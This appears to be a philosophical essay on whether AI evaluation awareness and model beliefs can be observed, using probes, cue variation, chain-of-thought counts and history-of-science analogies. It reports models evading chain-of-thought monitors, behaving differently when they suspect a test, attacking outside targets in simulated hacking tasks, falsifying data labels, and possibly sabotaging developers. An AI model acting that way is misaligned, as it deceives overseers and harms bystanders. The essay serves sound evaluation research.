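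The newest models probably make the problem worse. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, relays a finding from OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra. In some tests, it was also better at evading monitors that read the chain of thought. If both are true, the remarks that testers can count are becoming both more common and less reliable.

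### Changing the cues

Testers can vary the cues that suggest a test and record what the model does, rather than rely on its remarks. In the freight test, the payment stayed on hold in 92% of runs with the cues and 42% of runs without them. Checking whether a payment went out takes almost no judgement, so the result directly supports the claim that the model acts differently when testers remove the cues.

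If an AI system holds more payments when supplier names are made up and amounts are round, this supports the claim that it believes it is being tested only if the cues affect the payment through that belief. The same cues are also signs of fraud, and a careful clerk would hold the payment for that reason without suspecting a test. The testers could add runs with signs of fraud that don't suggest a test, such as a well-known supplier whose bank details changed that morning. They could also add runs with signs of a test that don't suggest fraud, such as a folder called "scenario_12". If the folder name alone raises the share of held payments, a belief about testing becomes a much better explanation.

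In one of OpenAI's tests, telling GPT-6 Astra that something was monitoring its reasoning could make it write a disproportionately shorter chain of thought. This is a clear difference in behaviour, and it makes counts of the model's remarks harder to interpret, because the model may write fewer of them in the runs where it has most reason to think about oversight.

cheema's complaint about Anthropic's document for Mythos 5.2 is that it gives little idea of how evaluation awareness changes the model's behaviour, in either direction or size. How common awareness is and how much it matters are separate questions. If a model suspects a test in 96% of runs but acts as it would have anyway, its test results are still a good guide to real use. If it suspects a test in only 10% of runs, but the suspicion makes it 50 percentage points less likely to break a rule, then the tests will understate its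 rule-breaking by 5 points.

OpenAI made a rough check of this kind with the replayed coding tasks. A monitor looked for actions that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to. It flagged 73 runs by GPT-5.6 Sol and 34 by the newer GPT-6 Astra, a reduction of 53%. On tasks where neither model had shown awareness of an evaluation in writing, the reduction was about 57%. Written awareness therefore doesn't explain why the newer model did better, though unwritten awareness still could, because selecting tasks by what the models wrote can't rule it out.

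For some scenarios, testers have no version without the cues. AISI gave GPT-6 Astra simulated hacking tasks in which internet access seemed to be available by accident. The model took malicious actions against outside targets in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they more explicitly ruled it out. This comparison measures the effect of the instruction well, but the model also often wrote, correctly, that the environment might be simulated, and AISI could not yet tell how far this influenced it. If the model attacks only when it has correctly recognised a simulation, the 60 runs are much weaker evidence about what it would do in reality. That possibility is not very reassuring, because Mythos 5 also wrote that its targets were simulated when they were real people.

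### The comparison with ape language research

Summerfield and colleagues, who work at AISI, think that much of the research on AI "scheming" repeats mistakes from the 1970s, when psychologists tried to teach human language to apes. Scheming means covertly and strategically pursuing goals that developers did not intend. The critique includes evidence of situational awareness because a model could use that awareness to deceive its testers.

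The ape research began with impressive stories. A chimpanzee called Washoe, who had learned 132 signs, saw a swan for the first time and signed "water bird". Without a record of her other signs, nobody could tell whether she had invented a name or had signed for the water and then the bird. Herbert Terrace, a psychologist who had hoped to show that apes could learn language, later documented every exchange between his chimpanzee Nim and the trainers. He found that the trainers had been prompting Nim without realising it. Nim's longest "sentence" was 16 signs that repeatedly asked for an orange. After Terrace published his results, funders withdrew from the field.

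Summerfield and colleagues blame the failures of ape-language research on researchers' excitement about an astonishing hypothesis they badly wanted to be true, reliance on anecdotes without proper controls, and the lack of a theory of what would count as language. They see similar faults in research on scheming. Some papers print striking excerpts from chains of thought and describe them in mental terms, and one stated that "models understand that they are scheming". In some experiments, researchers told the model to achieve its goal at all costs and then presented its unethical methods as a discovery. Summerfield and colleagues think the evidence was too weak to support strong claims that models can or cannot scheme, and ask for fewer anecdotes, better controls, clearer theories and less unwarranted mental language.

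The criticism was fair for much of the work available in mid-2025, and the freight log would be an anecdote like Washoe's "water bird" if the testers had stopped after one run. But the comparison has limits, because testers can run a scenario thousands of times and publish every word, whereas Washoe met her first swan only once. An anecdote is also more informative when the question is whether something dangerous can happen. One real attack by Mythos 5 was enough to show that a model might attack bystanders during a test. Järviniemi and colleagues then replaced the anecdote with a series of recorded trials, as Terrace had done.

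Controls have improved as well. Apollo gave GPT-6 Astra a simulated research task about the welfare of AI models, and the model falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs. It falsified none in 20,000 control runs, where the prompt explained the harm that inaccurate data would do. The original rate would have produced about 34 cases, so this is good evidence that the explanation changed the model's behaviour. Even so, Apollo did not treat the low rates as substantial evidence about whether the model was aligned, partly because the model so often showed awareness of being evaluated. More runs and better controls don't remove that difficulty if the model can recognise both conditions as tests.

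The complaint about mental language is harder to answer, because testers need some word for what they are counting. OpenAI counted "metagaming", which it defines as reasoning about grading or oversight that lies outside the scenario's story. A rater can apply the term without deciding whether the model believes it is in training, in a test or in real use, and without the model being right about which it is in. OpenAI chose this measure for practical reasons. o3 used words like "evaluation" and "training" almost interchangeably and sometimes switched between them, so OpenAI's researchers found it difficult to tell whether the model thought it was in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as intended.

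Calling a text "metagaming" still treats it as reasoning, but requires less inference than calling it "evaluation awareness". The term also covers remarks that a model makes outside tests. In a sample of ChatGPT's real traffic, OpenAI confirmed metagaming in about 0.03% of the model's replies. In the confirmed cases, there and in a sample of coding conversations, the models wrote about oversight but never showed awareness of being in real use.

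## Whether reading a model's internals counts as observing its beliefs

Testers have more reason to look at a model's activations when its written remarks reveal less. Nobody can see activations with the naked eye, but software can copy every one of them at any point in a run. To interpret the copies, researchers train small classifiers called probes, which turn activations into a score for some property, such as whether a statement is true or whether a prompt comes from a test. Biologists once had to decide whether microscopes showed them real parts of cells or only patterns of light, and researchers face a similar question about whether probes show them a model's beliefs.

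### How a probe works

A language model turns each token of its input into a long list of numbers, then passes the lists through a stack of layers that adjust them. A probe receives the numbers from one layer but not the text. Heidari and colleagues made a probe for evaluation awareness in four steps:

1. They took 16 pairs of prompts from earlier research. Both prompts in a pair set the same task, but one presented it as coming from a real user and the other as part of an evaluation.
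2. They ran the model on each prompt and recorded the activations at the last token.
3. They averaged the activations for each kind of prompt and subtracted one average from the other. The result is a direction, which they scaled to length 1.
4. They scored new prompts by how far their activations lay along that direction.

Suppose each list held only two numbers, and the averages were (5, 6) for the evaluation prompts and (2, 2) for the user prompts. Subtracting gives (3, 4), which has length 5, so the direction is (0.6, 0.8). A new prompt with activations (4, 5) scores 0.6 × 4 + 0.8 × 5 = 6.4. This is closer to the evaluation average's score of 7.8 than to the user average's 2.8, so the new prompt looks more like an evaluation. Many researchers replace the subtraction with logistic regression, which searches for the weights that best separate the labelled examples.

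Heidari and colleagues then tried their probes on 100 real ChatGPT conversations and 100 prompts from MASK, an honesty test. They repeated this with ten different samples for each of six models. They scored the probes the same way Needham and colleagues had scored models, so guessing would give 0.5. Every model had at least one layer where the probe scored above 0.7.

### Changing the activations

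A probe can sort prompts well by using information that the model doesn't use. Similarly, yellow fingers are a sign of lung disease because smoking causes both, but cleaning the fingers doesn't treat the disease. Researchers test whether a direction in the activations affects the model's output by steering, which means adding a multiple of that direction to the activations while the model generates text and seeing what changes.

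Heidari and colleagues steered four models on 1,000 prompts from MASK and graded the answers on their 0-to-3 scale for evaluation awareness. Steering towards the evaluation side raised the average grade by up to about 1.5 for Qwen3-8B, 0.7 for Olmo3-7B and 0.2 for Olmo3-32B. The fourth model responded erratically and often wrote nothing. Steering the other way did not reliably lower the grades, which were already close to zero.

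Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, compared probes for deception, sycophancy and awareness of high stakes in one model. They found that the best layer for steering along a direction could come well before the best layer for detecting it. Steering could also change how a model perceives a situation without changing its behaviour to match, or the reverse. Successful steering at one layer therefore doesn't confirm a probe's reading at another.

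### What made microscopes trustworthy

Ian Hacking argued in *Microscopes* that people learn to see with a microscope by using it, and complained that his fellow philosophers thought of it as a box to peer through. He said a beginner can't tell a speck of dust from a fruit fly's salivary gland until she has started dissecting flies. A biologist becomes surer that part of a cell is where the image shows it when she injects fluid into just that part, watching the needle go through the cell wall and the fluid come out as she turns a screw.

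She needs no theory of optics to do this. Hacking accepted that building a microscope takes theory but denied that using one does, and any physics involved has nothing to do with cells. He also gave weight to agreement between instruments. Electron microscopes and fluorescence microscopes rely on different physical processes, yet both show the same small spots in blood platelets. It would be an absurd coincidence if two such different instruments produced the same false image.

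In *The Concept of Observation in Science and Philosophy* (1982), Dudley Shapere argued that scientists can observe something without an image of it. His example was the centre of the sun. Most of the energy from nuclear fusion there changes form close to where it starts and then takes perhaps ten million years to reach the surface, as Fowler explained in *The Case of the Missing Solar Neutrinos* (1978). Particles called neutrinos, however, fly straight out. Almost nothing interferes with them on the way, so Shapere held that physicists who detect them are observing the sun's core directly. On his account, what scientists can observe depends on what they already know, so they can observe more as they learn more.

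*Shapere on Observation* objects that Shapere's definition is all or nothing, while interference is a matter of degree. It argues that even a definition based on how much the information changes on the way doesn't give a sufficient condition for observing something. This matters for the missing neutrinos of Fowler's title. Early detectors registered too few neutrinos, and physicists eventually found that many had changed on the way into types those detectors couldn't register.

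In *Experience generalized*, Norton goes further than Shapere. He argues that experience has always gotten its authority from an unbroken physical connection with the thing experienced, not from human sense organs. He therefore thinks Hacking used the wrong standard when he asked whether we see through a microscope.

Researchers observe activations at least as directly as physicists observe the sun's core, by Norton's standard or Shapere's. The case for observing beliefs is weaker because no theory specifies which activations a belief would produce, whereas Shapere's physicists knew from nuclear physics which reactions release neutrinos. Steering also differs from Hacking's injection, in which the biologist can recognise both the needle and the cell wall. The researcher's only reason to call a direction "being tested" is that she labelled her examples that way.

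### The calibration circle

To train a probe for belief, researchers need examples in which they already know what the model believes. In practice, they label something else. For a truth probe, they label sentences as true or false and assume that the model believes the true ones. In the 16 pairs, the labels record how each prompt described the situation, whether or not the model accepted the description. Deception detectors have the same problem. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* points out that training a model to deceive doesn't solve it, because researchers would still have to work out what that model believed and wanted.

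Researchers could also train a model to report its beliefs honestly and use the reports as labels. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) proves that training can't guarantee honest reports if it depends only on the model's behaviour. In one of the paper's examples, developers reward a model when its verdict on a piece of code matches an engineer's. As long as the engineer makes no mistakes, a model that reports its own opinion earns the same reward as one that predicts the engineer's. The two differ only on code with faults too subtle for the engineer to notice, which appears only after training. The proof means that nobody can treat the reports as certain, though it doesn't show that the dishonest outcome is likely.

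The makers of early thermometers faced the same circular problem, as the philosopher Hasok Chang recounts in *Inventing Temperature* (2004). To check that mercury expands equally for each degree of heat, they would have had to compare its volume with the true temperature, which they had no trustworthy thermometer to measure. They first used people's sense of hot and cold to check crude instruments that showed only rises and falls in temperature. With those instruments, they then found that water freezes and boils at nearly constant temperatures. The boiling point turned out to vary with the vessel, so they switched to the steam above the water, whose temperature was steadier.

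Scientists still needed a way to measure temperatures between the fixed points. In the 1840s the French physicist Victor Regnault required only that thermometers of the same type agree with one another. Mercury thermometers made from different kinds of glass disagreed by several degrees at high temperatures, while thermometers containing air at different densities agreed closely. Regnault could therefore prefer air to mercury without knowing the true temperature in any of his experiments. Chang calls the general method epistemic iteration, in which scientists use an imperfect standard to build a better one, which can then correct the first.

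Probe researchers can follow this example. For fixed points, they could use beliefs that a model almost certainly holds if it has beliefs at all, such as that Paris is in France. They can also apply Regnault's test by training probes on different examples and checking whether the probes agree on new ones.

Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, compared two probes on a Llama model. She trained the first in the usual way, to separate benchmark questions from ordinary chatbot requests. When she rewrote ordinary requests as multiple-choice questions or structured problems, this probe classified 94.5% of them as evaluations. She trained the second on tests and real requests that each came in both formats, and it classified only 7.2% of the rewritten requests as evaluations. The first probe had mostly learned to recognise the format. Microscopists had a similar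 problem in the 1860s, when they were still arguing about whether certain globules, which were in fact produced by the instrument, belonged to living tissue.

The second probe may be wrong too. Devbunova's informal "tests" were opening lines from a collection of dialogues, so the probe may have learned to recognise that collection. Regnault's method exposes bad instruments, but it misses a fault they all share, because their readings will still agree.

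### Standards for a belief

*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) proposes four conditions that would make it useful to treat an internal state as a belief, without requiring proof that it is one. A state can meet each condition to a greater or lesser degree.

The first is accuracy. On subjects where the model should know the answers, the states a probe finds should mostly match the facts, since true beliefs are supposed to help explain why the model performs well. Accuracy alone isn't enough, because a probe that detected "most Westerners believe this" would also be accurate on nearly any list of settled facts.

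Coherence requires the readings to be consistent with one another, so a model that represents "Paris is in France" as true should represent "Paris is not in France" as false. Herrmann and Levinstein had earlier tested another team's probes on sentences like these. On a set of common facts, accuracy fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60% when they added negations, even after they had trained the probes on other negated sentences.

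Uniformity requires the same method of reading to work across subjects, from the locations of cities to the sizes of numbers. Herrmann and Levinstein cite some weak evidence against uniformity. The direction that marks truth can differ even between positive and negative statements about cities.

The last condition, use, requires the model to rely on the state when it produces its output. Suppose a model recommends an umbrella for a walk in the rain. If researchers push its activations for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsehood, it should start recommending something else, such as holding a newspaper overhead.

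Herrmann and Levinstein looked inside models partly because models in 2024 did little besides produce text. Models now do much more, so researchers have more behavior to compare with a probe's readings. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) compared the two in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* They trained a truth probe on 800 true and 800 false statements, then had Llama 3.3 70B play historical figures such as Charles Darwin. They used the probe to score falsehoods that people of the period believed, such as that an ether carries light, on a scale where 0 is typical of false statements and 1 of true ones. They also wrote such claims into the model's own answers and asked whether it was sure.

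Training the model on 300 answers in character raised the probe's scores for these falsehoods by only 0.05, and the model defended them 14.2% of the time. A more thorough kind of character training raised the scores by 0.124 and the rate of defence to 62.3%. Both the probe and the questioning suggest that the first model was mostly acting and that the second had changed more, which is a modest version of the agreement that impressed Hacking. But in a third model, which other training had made misaligned, the scores for denials and endorsements of historical atrocities rose by more, 0.28, yet the model defended false claims slightly less often than the second, at 56%. Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge that their probes may track how coherent or likely a statement is. The result is therefore good evidence that the probes detect something correlated with belief, but weaker evidence that they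 detect belief itself.

Retraining also changed the truth direction. In the third model, its cosine with the original was about 0.58, where 1 would mean no change and 0 no relation. The researchers had to fit a new probe to each retrained model.

### A representation of being tested

Heidari and colleagues' probes avoid Devbunova's main criticism because the two prompts in each pair have the same format. The probes meet the accuracy condition to a moderate degree, and the steering results suggest that they also partly meet the condition of use.

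The probe scores agree much less with other evidence. Heidari and colleagues compared each prompt's probe score with the grade for what the model wrote. The correlation stayed below 0.19 across all six models and every layer, and for four of the models the best result was no better than that of random directions. A model might notice a test and have no reason to mention it, so the probe could still be right, but the written remarks do not independently confirm it.

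Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, found a similar gap. They reworded questions about whether a model was under its developers' oversight until models answered worse than chance. Probes could still separate tests from real use almost perfectly, scoring above 0.98, so the information was available in the activations, but the models did not use it to answer. Only 1 of 15 correlations between the paper's measures of test awareness across models was statistically significant, whereas different thermometers turned out to measure a single quantity.

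Heidari and colleagues found a direction that correlates with the belief and can affect what a model writes. Their pairs differ in words that refer to evaluation, so the direction may represent the subject of evaluation rather than the belief that one is under way. Steering with it would then make a model write about tests without making it believe it is in one. To separate the two, researchers could score requests along this direction when real users want help writing an exam. They could also steer the freight model and see whether it holds more payments. Nayan and colleagues began to test this kind of effect in small Gemma models, where steering changed performance on three other tasks and random directions did not.

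### A map of the maze

Arghal and colleagues also recorded the grid-navigating model's activations before it began to reason about a move, and trained probes to predict from them what each square contained. A linear probe, which only weighs and adds the activations, classified 39.1% of the squares correctly. A small neural network, which can combine them in more complicated ways, classified about 70% correctly. The maps it recovered were blurred, with several neighbouring squares marked as the goal, but its best estimate of the goal's position was off by less than two squares on average.

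They then checked whether the model's moves made sense on the recovered map. On average, 82.5% of the moves were the best available on that map, and 57.9% of the moves that were mistakes in the real grid would have been correct on it. If a traveller takes a wrong turning that would have been right on an old map, we have some reason to think that she is following the old map. One of the main reasons we attribute beliefs is to explain mistakes. None of the studies of whether models believe they are being tested has evidence of this kind.

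The figure needs a baseline, though, because a map with random errors would also make some mistakes look sensible, especially in open grids, where two moves are often equally good. The share of mistakes that looked sensible was 88.4% in the most open grids where the model made any mistakes and 37.4% in the most maze-like ones. The real grid also fitted about 87% of the model's moves, slightly more than the recovered map did.

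The interventions were less successful. Arghal and colleagues replaced activations with those from a run with a different goal or model position. This affected the model's moves only when they replaced every layer at once, either at the tokens describing the grid or just before the model gave its move. Replacing every layer at the grid's tokens is nearly the same as giving the model a different grid, so it doesn't show which internal state guides the moves, and the researchers leave the causal question open.

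This result comes closer to identifying a belief than the work on whether models recognise that they are being tested, but until someone settles the causal question, the map is only a promising correlate. It is also little evidence of what the model wants. It shows roughly where the goal square is, and it could look the same if the model had been instructed to avoid that square. The evidence that the model is trying to reach the goal still comes mainly from where it goes. Probes also recovered some of its plans, correctly predicting its next move 66% of the time after it had reasoned, compared with 25% for guessing, but a planned move is only the next step towards whatever the model is pursuing.

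### Beliefs without a single internal state

Dennett described a chess program designer who said that a rival program thinks it should get its queen out early. The remark was useful to anyone playing against that program, yet no line of its code stated this rule, and the tendency came from many parts working together. A language model's beliefs might be like this. Herrmann and Levinstein allow that a model could keep track of the truth in a piecemeal way, with different methods for different subjects. It would then have beliefs in some sense, but no single representation of them.

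Anyone who attributes beliefs from the intentional stance can easily accept that a probe may find no internal state matching a belief. The predictions that Smolin and Wilder made from inferred degrees of belief would be just as good even if no probe ever found such a state. On a causal account like Borsboom's, something in the model has to produce the answers, but it could be spread over many layers and tokens.

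A failed probe is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks a belief, because another method, or the same method applied elsewhere in the model, may give a different result. In Nemotron3-49B, one of the models Heidari and colleagues studied, the probe was close to chance in most layers when it read the last token, but it worked in the middle layers when they averaged over all the tokens. If Arghal and colleagues had not also tried a neural network probe, the linear probe's poor maps would have suggested that the grid model had little information about its surroundings.

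A probe's failure to detect a belief is more informative when researchers know how often the probe succeeds. Suppose that a probe detects a belief about testing in 80% of runs where the freight model has it, and gives a false alarm in 10% of runs where it doesn't. If a tester initially thought there was a 50% chance that the model had the belief, a negative reading should lower her estimate to about 18%. But to measure the 80% detection rate, she would need runs in which she already knew that the model had the belief, and the obvious ones are those where the prompt announces the test. A model that has inferred from odd supplier names that it may be in a test could represent this differently from one that has been told, and the probe might miss the inferred belief far more often.

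## Whether less observable claims are harder to test

A tester who reads "this may be a test" in a log needs few assumptions to report that the string is there. If she uses a probe's score to report that the system holds a belief, she also has to trust the probe and the examples researchers used to train it. How hard a claim is to test depends partly on how far it goes beyond what people can observe, but usually more on whether there is good reason to accept the assumptions it needs.

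### A line drawn across a continuum

Maxwell, in *The Ontological Status of Theoretical Entities*, arranged ways of looking at things in a series that runs from looking through a vacuum to looking through a window pane, spectacles, binoculars, a weak microscope and a powerful one. If observation requires nothing between the eye and the object, a woman looking through a closed window can only infer that it is raining. Maxwell thought that people could say where observation ends only by choosing a point in the series, and that they would choose different points for different purposes. Someone checking how much detail a microscope can show, for example, will take what she sees through her spectacles for granted.

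*Testability and Meaning* (Carnap, 1936) calls a predicate observable for a person if, in suitable circumstances, she can decide whether it applies after a few observations. "Red" is observable for most people but not for someone who is colour-blind. The strength of an electric field is not observable for anyone, because a person would first have to make many observations to establish that she had the right instruments. Carnap admitted that this was an "arbitrary line", but thought that moving it would have very little effect on which sentences people can test.

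We can arrange the evidence in the freight test in a similar series. A tester might read a log, run a text search over thousands of logs, read another model's summary of a log, look at a grade from 0 to 3, or look at a probe's score. Where observation ends depends on her purpose, since someone who studies the grader will question grades that another researcher uses as data. This series differs from Maxwell's in that a grade discards nearly everything in the log, while a stronger microscope shows more of the specimen.

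Van Fraassen's reply that a vague line does no harm also applies to Maxwell's series. According to the lecture notes *Bas C. van Fraassen*, he counted anything people see with the unaided eye as clearly observable and a subatomic particle in a cloud chamber as clearly unobservable.

Maxwell also argued that the line between observation and theory could move. A mutant might be born who sees X-rays as other people see light, so he thought any non-logical term might one day become an observation term. Churchland later imagined people born with electron microscopes attached to their left eyes, who would presumably say that they see viruses. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, van Fraassen could reply that viruses are observable if we accept these people as members of our scientific community. Otherwise, these people are only reliable indicators, like anyone else with a microscope.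 Similarly, when a laboratory uses one model to inspect another's activations, the activations may be observable to "us" if the inspecting model counts as a colleague, but not if it counts as equipment.

Van Fraassen thought that claims about unobservable things can still be tested. *Constructive Empiricism Now* (van Fraassen, 2001) suggests that we think of instruments as devices that create new phenomena for people to see, rather than as windows onto a hidden world. It compares a microscope's image to a rainbow, which everyone can see and a camera can record, although no coloured arch stands where it appears. We can check how a tree's reflection in a lake corresponds to the tree by looking at both, but we have to assume that a microscope image corresponds to a tiny organism. We also have to assume that a probe's score corresponds to a belief, because nobody can observe the belief directly.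 But van Fraassen also says that the phenomena instruments create can be enough to refute a theory.

A story of Maxwell's shows that people can test a claim about something well before they can see it. In a world without microscopes, a scientist proposes that tiny creatures called "crobes" spread disease. He recommends washing, keeping away from the sick, and treating whatever they have touched with heat or poison. Within ten years the death rate falls by 40%. Philosophers object that crobes are unobservable in principle, until somebody invents the microscope and people see them. People already had good evidence for crobes by then, because the theory's advice had worked.

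### Three ways of being far from observation

In *Dimensions of observability*, the philosopher Peter Kosso replaced the single line with several scales. He looked at how information travels from a thing to a person, and used the relevant scientific theories to describe the journey. Three of his scales are useful here:

- **Directness:** how few steps there are between the thing and the person.
- **Amount of interpretation:** how much theory the person needs to get from what reaches her to a claim about the thing.
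- **Independence:** how far that theory can be justified without relying on the claim that she wants to test.

In a book on the same subject, Kosso described the dimensions as generally orthogonal, meaning that a position on one does not determine a position on another. For example, a probe's score is in one way more direct than a remark in the chain of thought, because software copies the activations before the model turns them into words. But the score needs far more interpretation, because readers can't understand it without knowing how researchers trained the probe, while anyone who reads English can understand the remark.

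The six reports about the freight test also come out differently on the three scales:

| Report | Directness | Interpretation needed | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The log contains the string | high | very little | high |
| 2. The model wrote that it might be being tested | high | little, unless "wrote" means "asserted" | high, unless "wrote" means "asserted" |
| 3. It acts differently without the cues | fairly high | a comparison of counts | high |
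| 4. It believes that it is being tested | low for a hidden state, higher for a pattern of behaviour | a good deal | moderate at best |
| 5. It is situationally aware | low | more than for a single belief | mixed |
| 6. It wants to pass so that it will be deployed | low | the most | low |

Situational awareness gets a mixed grade for independence because it combines two claims. Testers invented the freight company, so they can establish the model's actual situation without a theory of its mind, but they need such a theory to establish what the model believes its situation is. The claim that the model wishes to be deployed gets the lowest grade, because the evidence for it depends on an assumption about what the model believes.

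Kosso thought that some dimensions matter more than others as evidence, and independence seems to matter most. *Observation* (Kosso 1998) considers the worry that testing a theory by observation is circular because theories influence all observations. Kosso suggests that a test can avoid this circularity if the theories behind the observation are independent of the theory being tested. For example, evidence from neutrinos produced in the sun's core depends on many steps and a lot of theory, but it still allows demanding tests.

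People trust direct observation more than they should. In *The epistemological status of the direct and indirect observation distinction*, Ahmed (2025) describes a 1998 discussion in which prominent astrophysicists linked conclusive evidence for black holes with "direct" observation, without saying why direct access would be better. Ahmed argues that an observation's trustworthiness depends on the reliability of the method and the assumptions behind it, which has to be judged case by case. He adds that scientists whose results conflict may call one result direct just to give it more authority. The same caution applies when someone presents a chain of thought or a probe's score as a direct view of what a model thinks.

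### Claims that people can confirm but not test

Carnap distinguished confirmable sentences from testable ones. A sentence is confirmable if we know what observations would support it. It is testable if we also know how to produce the conditions for making those observations. A sentence can therefore be confirmable without being testable.

Neither requires proof. Carnap pointed out that even "There is a white sheet of paper on this table" implies endless predictions about what further looking, touching and chemical analysis would reveal, so nobody can finish checking it. We accept the sentence after a few observations, and he regarded the decision to stop there as a practical one. The same applies to "The log contains the string", which implies that the next person to open the file will find it there too. So the first of the six reports can quickly get more support than the last, but both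 remain open to correction.

To show how a claim could be confirmable but not testable, Carnap imagined a disease that doctors can recognise but don't know how to produce. Some patients develop a certain symptom and others never do. Doctors may want a word for people who would show the symptom if they caught the disease. To find out whether a healthy person belongs to this group, they can only wait to see if he falls ill. But if they discover that all the patients with the symptom, and none of the others, have a certain chemical property of the blood, they can test healthy people by taking blood.

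Many of the most important claims about AI systems resemble the claim about the healthy person. One example is "This model would sabotage its developers if it were certain of getting away with it." Testers don't know how to produce that condition, because they can't make a model certain that nobody is watching. They know roughly what would confirm the claim, and a real incident might confirm it by chance. A probe could one day serve the same purpose as the blood test. But Carnap's doctors discovered the property of the blood by examining people who had caught the disease. To validate a probe in the same way, researchers would need to observe how some models behaved when they were certain of getting away with sabotage.

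Laboratories could also make a claim about belief testable by defining belief, for example, as what the model says when they ask it afterwards. But a different definition can reverse which model counts as having the belief more often, as it did in the figures for Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6.

### The assumptions that come with a test

The French physicist Pierre Duhem argued that scientists never test a hypothesis on its own, because it predicts nothing observable until they combine it with further assumptions, usually called auxiliary assumptions. If the prediction fails, logic shows only that the hypothesis or at least one of the assumptions is false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a thermometer. A reading counts for or against a claim about a patient's temperature only if thermometers of that kind, used in that way, are roughly accurate, whether or not the nurse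 has ever thought about that assumption.

Suppose the freight model had held the same number of payments with and without the cues. This would count against the claim that the cues made it believe it was being tested, but only if the model had some reason to act differently in a test and did not already suspect one in the runs without the cues. Its behavior must also have had room to change, since a model that always follows the approval rule will hold every payment whatever it believes. A tester who wanted to save the claim could argue that one of these assumptions was false.

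Elliott Sober proposed a rule to limit this freedom. He argues that testing a hypothesis always means testing it against a rival. The test needs auxiliary assumptions that make some observation more probable under one hypothesis than under the other. The tester must also have good reasons for these assumptions, and those reasons must not depend on accepting either hypothesis or on whether the observation occurred.

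Suppose a tester wants to know how often the freight model remarks on testing when it does not believe it is being tested. If she identifies the runs without the belief by looking for runs without remarks, the rate will be zero, and she will conclude that every remark is a sure sign of belief. Her data fit this conclusion only because she used the remarks to decide which runs had the belief.

Sebastian Lutz (2010), in *On Sober's Criterion of Contrastive Testability*, argues that Sober's restrictions are too weak because they let almost any theory count as empirically significant. If so, satisfying Sober's rule does little to show that a theory of AI minds is testable, though failing it would still be a bad sign, since a weak requirement should be easy to meet. Lutz (2011), in *On a Contrastive Criterion of Testability I*, adds that the rule implies that if one group of people is justified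 in believing something, every group is.

This last consequence is especially implausible for AI, because developers have information that outsiders lack. A model might hold the payment because its training text contained a very similar story. The developer can search the training data for such a story, but an outside tester usually can't. Mossel (2026) argues in *LLMs, Reasoning and Plagiarism* that nobody can refute claims that language models reason as long as companies withhold their training data and the transcripts of their models' work. That is too strong as a general rule, since outsiders can write new problems that no training text could have contained. Mossel also suggests comparing how models do on older and newer knowledge. But he is right that secrecy can prevent a test. In such cases the obstacle is a company's decision, and the claim may be no less observable than many others.

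Duhem's argument treats auxiliary assumptions as premises, which are either true or false. Dethier (2019), in *How to do Things With Theory*, argues that scientists use them more like tools, which are more or less reliable. Dethier's view fits the classifiers that testers use to sort logs. Classifiers make mistakes, so "the classifier is right" would be a false premise, but testers who know how often a classifier is right can allow for its mistakes.

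### What distance does to the evidence

To see how much a classifier's mistakes matter, suppose that the freight model either believes that it is being tested in every run of a scenario or never does. If it has the belief, it writes a remark about testing in 80% of runs. If it doesn't, it writes one in 20%. The likelihood ratio tells us how many times more probable a piece of evidence is if a hypothesis is true than if it is false. For a remark that a tester reads herself, it is

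0.8 / 0.2 = 4.

Now suppose that she relies on a classifier that correctly reports whether a log contains a remark 90% of the time. It can report a remark because there is one, or by mistake because there isn't:

- With the belief: 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74
- Without the belief: 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.26

The likelihood ratio falls to 0.74 / 0.26, or about 2.8. If the tester started at 50% confidence in the belief, the classifier's report raises it to 74%, whereas reading the remark herself would have raised it to 80%.

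She can make up the loss by running the scenario again. If the two runs are independent, she can multiply their ratios. Two reports of a remark then give a combined ratio of about 8.1, which raises her confidence to 89%. That is stronger evidence than one remark she read herself.

Even a very long chain need not make a claim untestable. Suppose ten classifiers each report what the previous one said, and each independently makes mistakes 10% of the time. The ratio for the last report is only about 1.14. A report of no remark is equally strong evidence against the belief, so the tester needs 11 more reports of remarks than reports of their absence to bring the combined ratio back to 4. If the model has the belief, this should take about 170 runs on average, which she could leave running overnight.

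Repetition works less well if the mistakes are not independent. Suppose that the classifier never misreads a log, but there is a 10% chance that somebody swapped its two labels, so that it reports a remark exactly when there isn't one. More runs would give a better estimate of how often it reports a remark, but they would never reveal whether the labels were swapped. The ratio could not rise above 0.9 / 0.1, or 9, however many runs there were. Reading a few logs would help more than another thousand runs, because it could reveal a swap.

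So far we have assumed that a model without the belief remarks on testing in only 20% of runs. Suppose instead that such remarks are a habit, like the use of "Redwood" by OpenAI's models, and the true figure is 80%. The classifier then reports a remark with probability 0.74 whether or not the model has the belief. The ratio is 1, so the report is no evidence either way. Repeating the test doesn't help, because multiplying ratios of 1 still gives 1.

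A tester will usually be unsure whether the model has such a habit. Suppose she thinks it equally likely that the figure is 20% or 80%, whether or not the model has the belief in this scenario. If the classifier reports remarks in about 74% of very many runs, she can rule out a model that has neither the belief nor the habit. But a model with only the habit would produce the same reports as a model with the belief. She gave the habit a probability of one half, so the ratio cannot exceed 2 and her confidence cannot rise above about 67%.

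| What stands between the tester and the belief | Ratio for one report | Highest ratio from any number of runs |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing but the remark | 4 | no limit |
| A classifier that makes independent mistakes | 2.8 | no limit |
| The same classifier, with even odds that remarks are a habit | 1.5 | 2 |
| The same classifier, when remarks are certainly a habit | 1 | 1 |

Extra steps between the tester and the belief therefore weaken each piece of evidence, but more evidence can often make up for this. An unsupported assumption limits how much she can learn from any amount of the same evidence. To get past that limit, she needs a different experiment, such as one that changes the cues and records payments instead of remarks. A probe whose errors are unrelated to the model's habits of phrasing would also help.

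### Whether warnings of catastrophe can be tested

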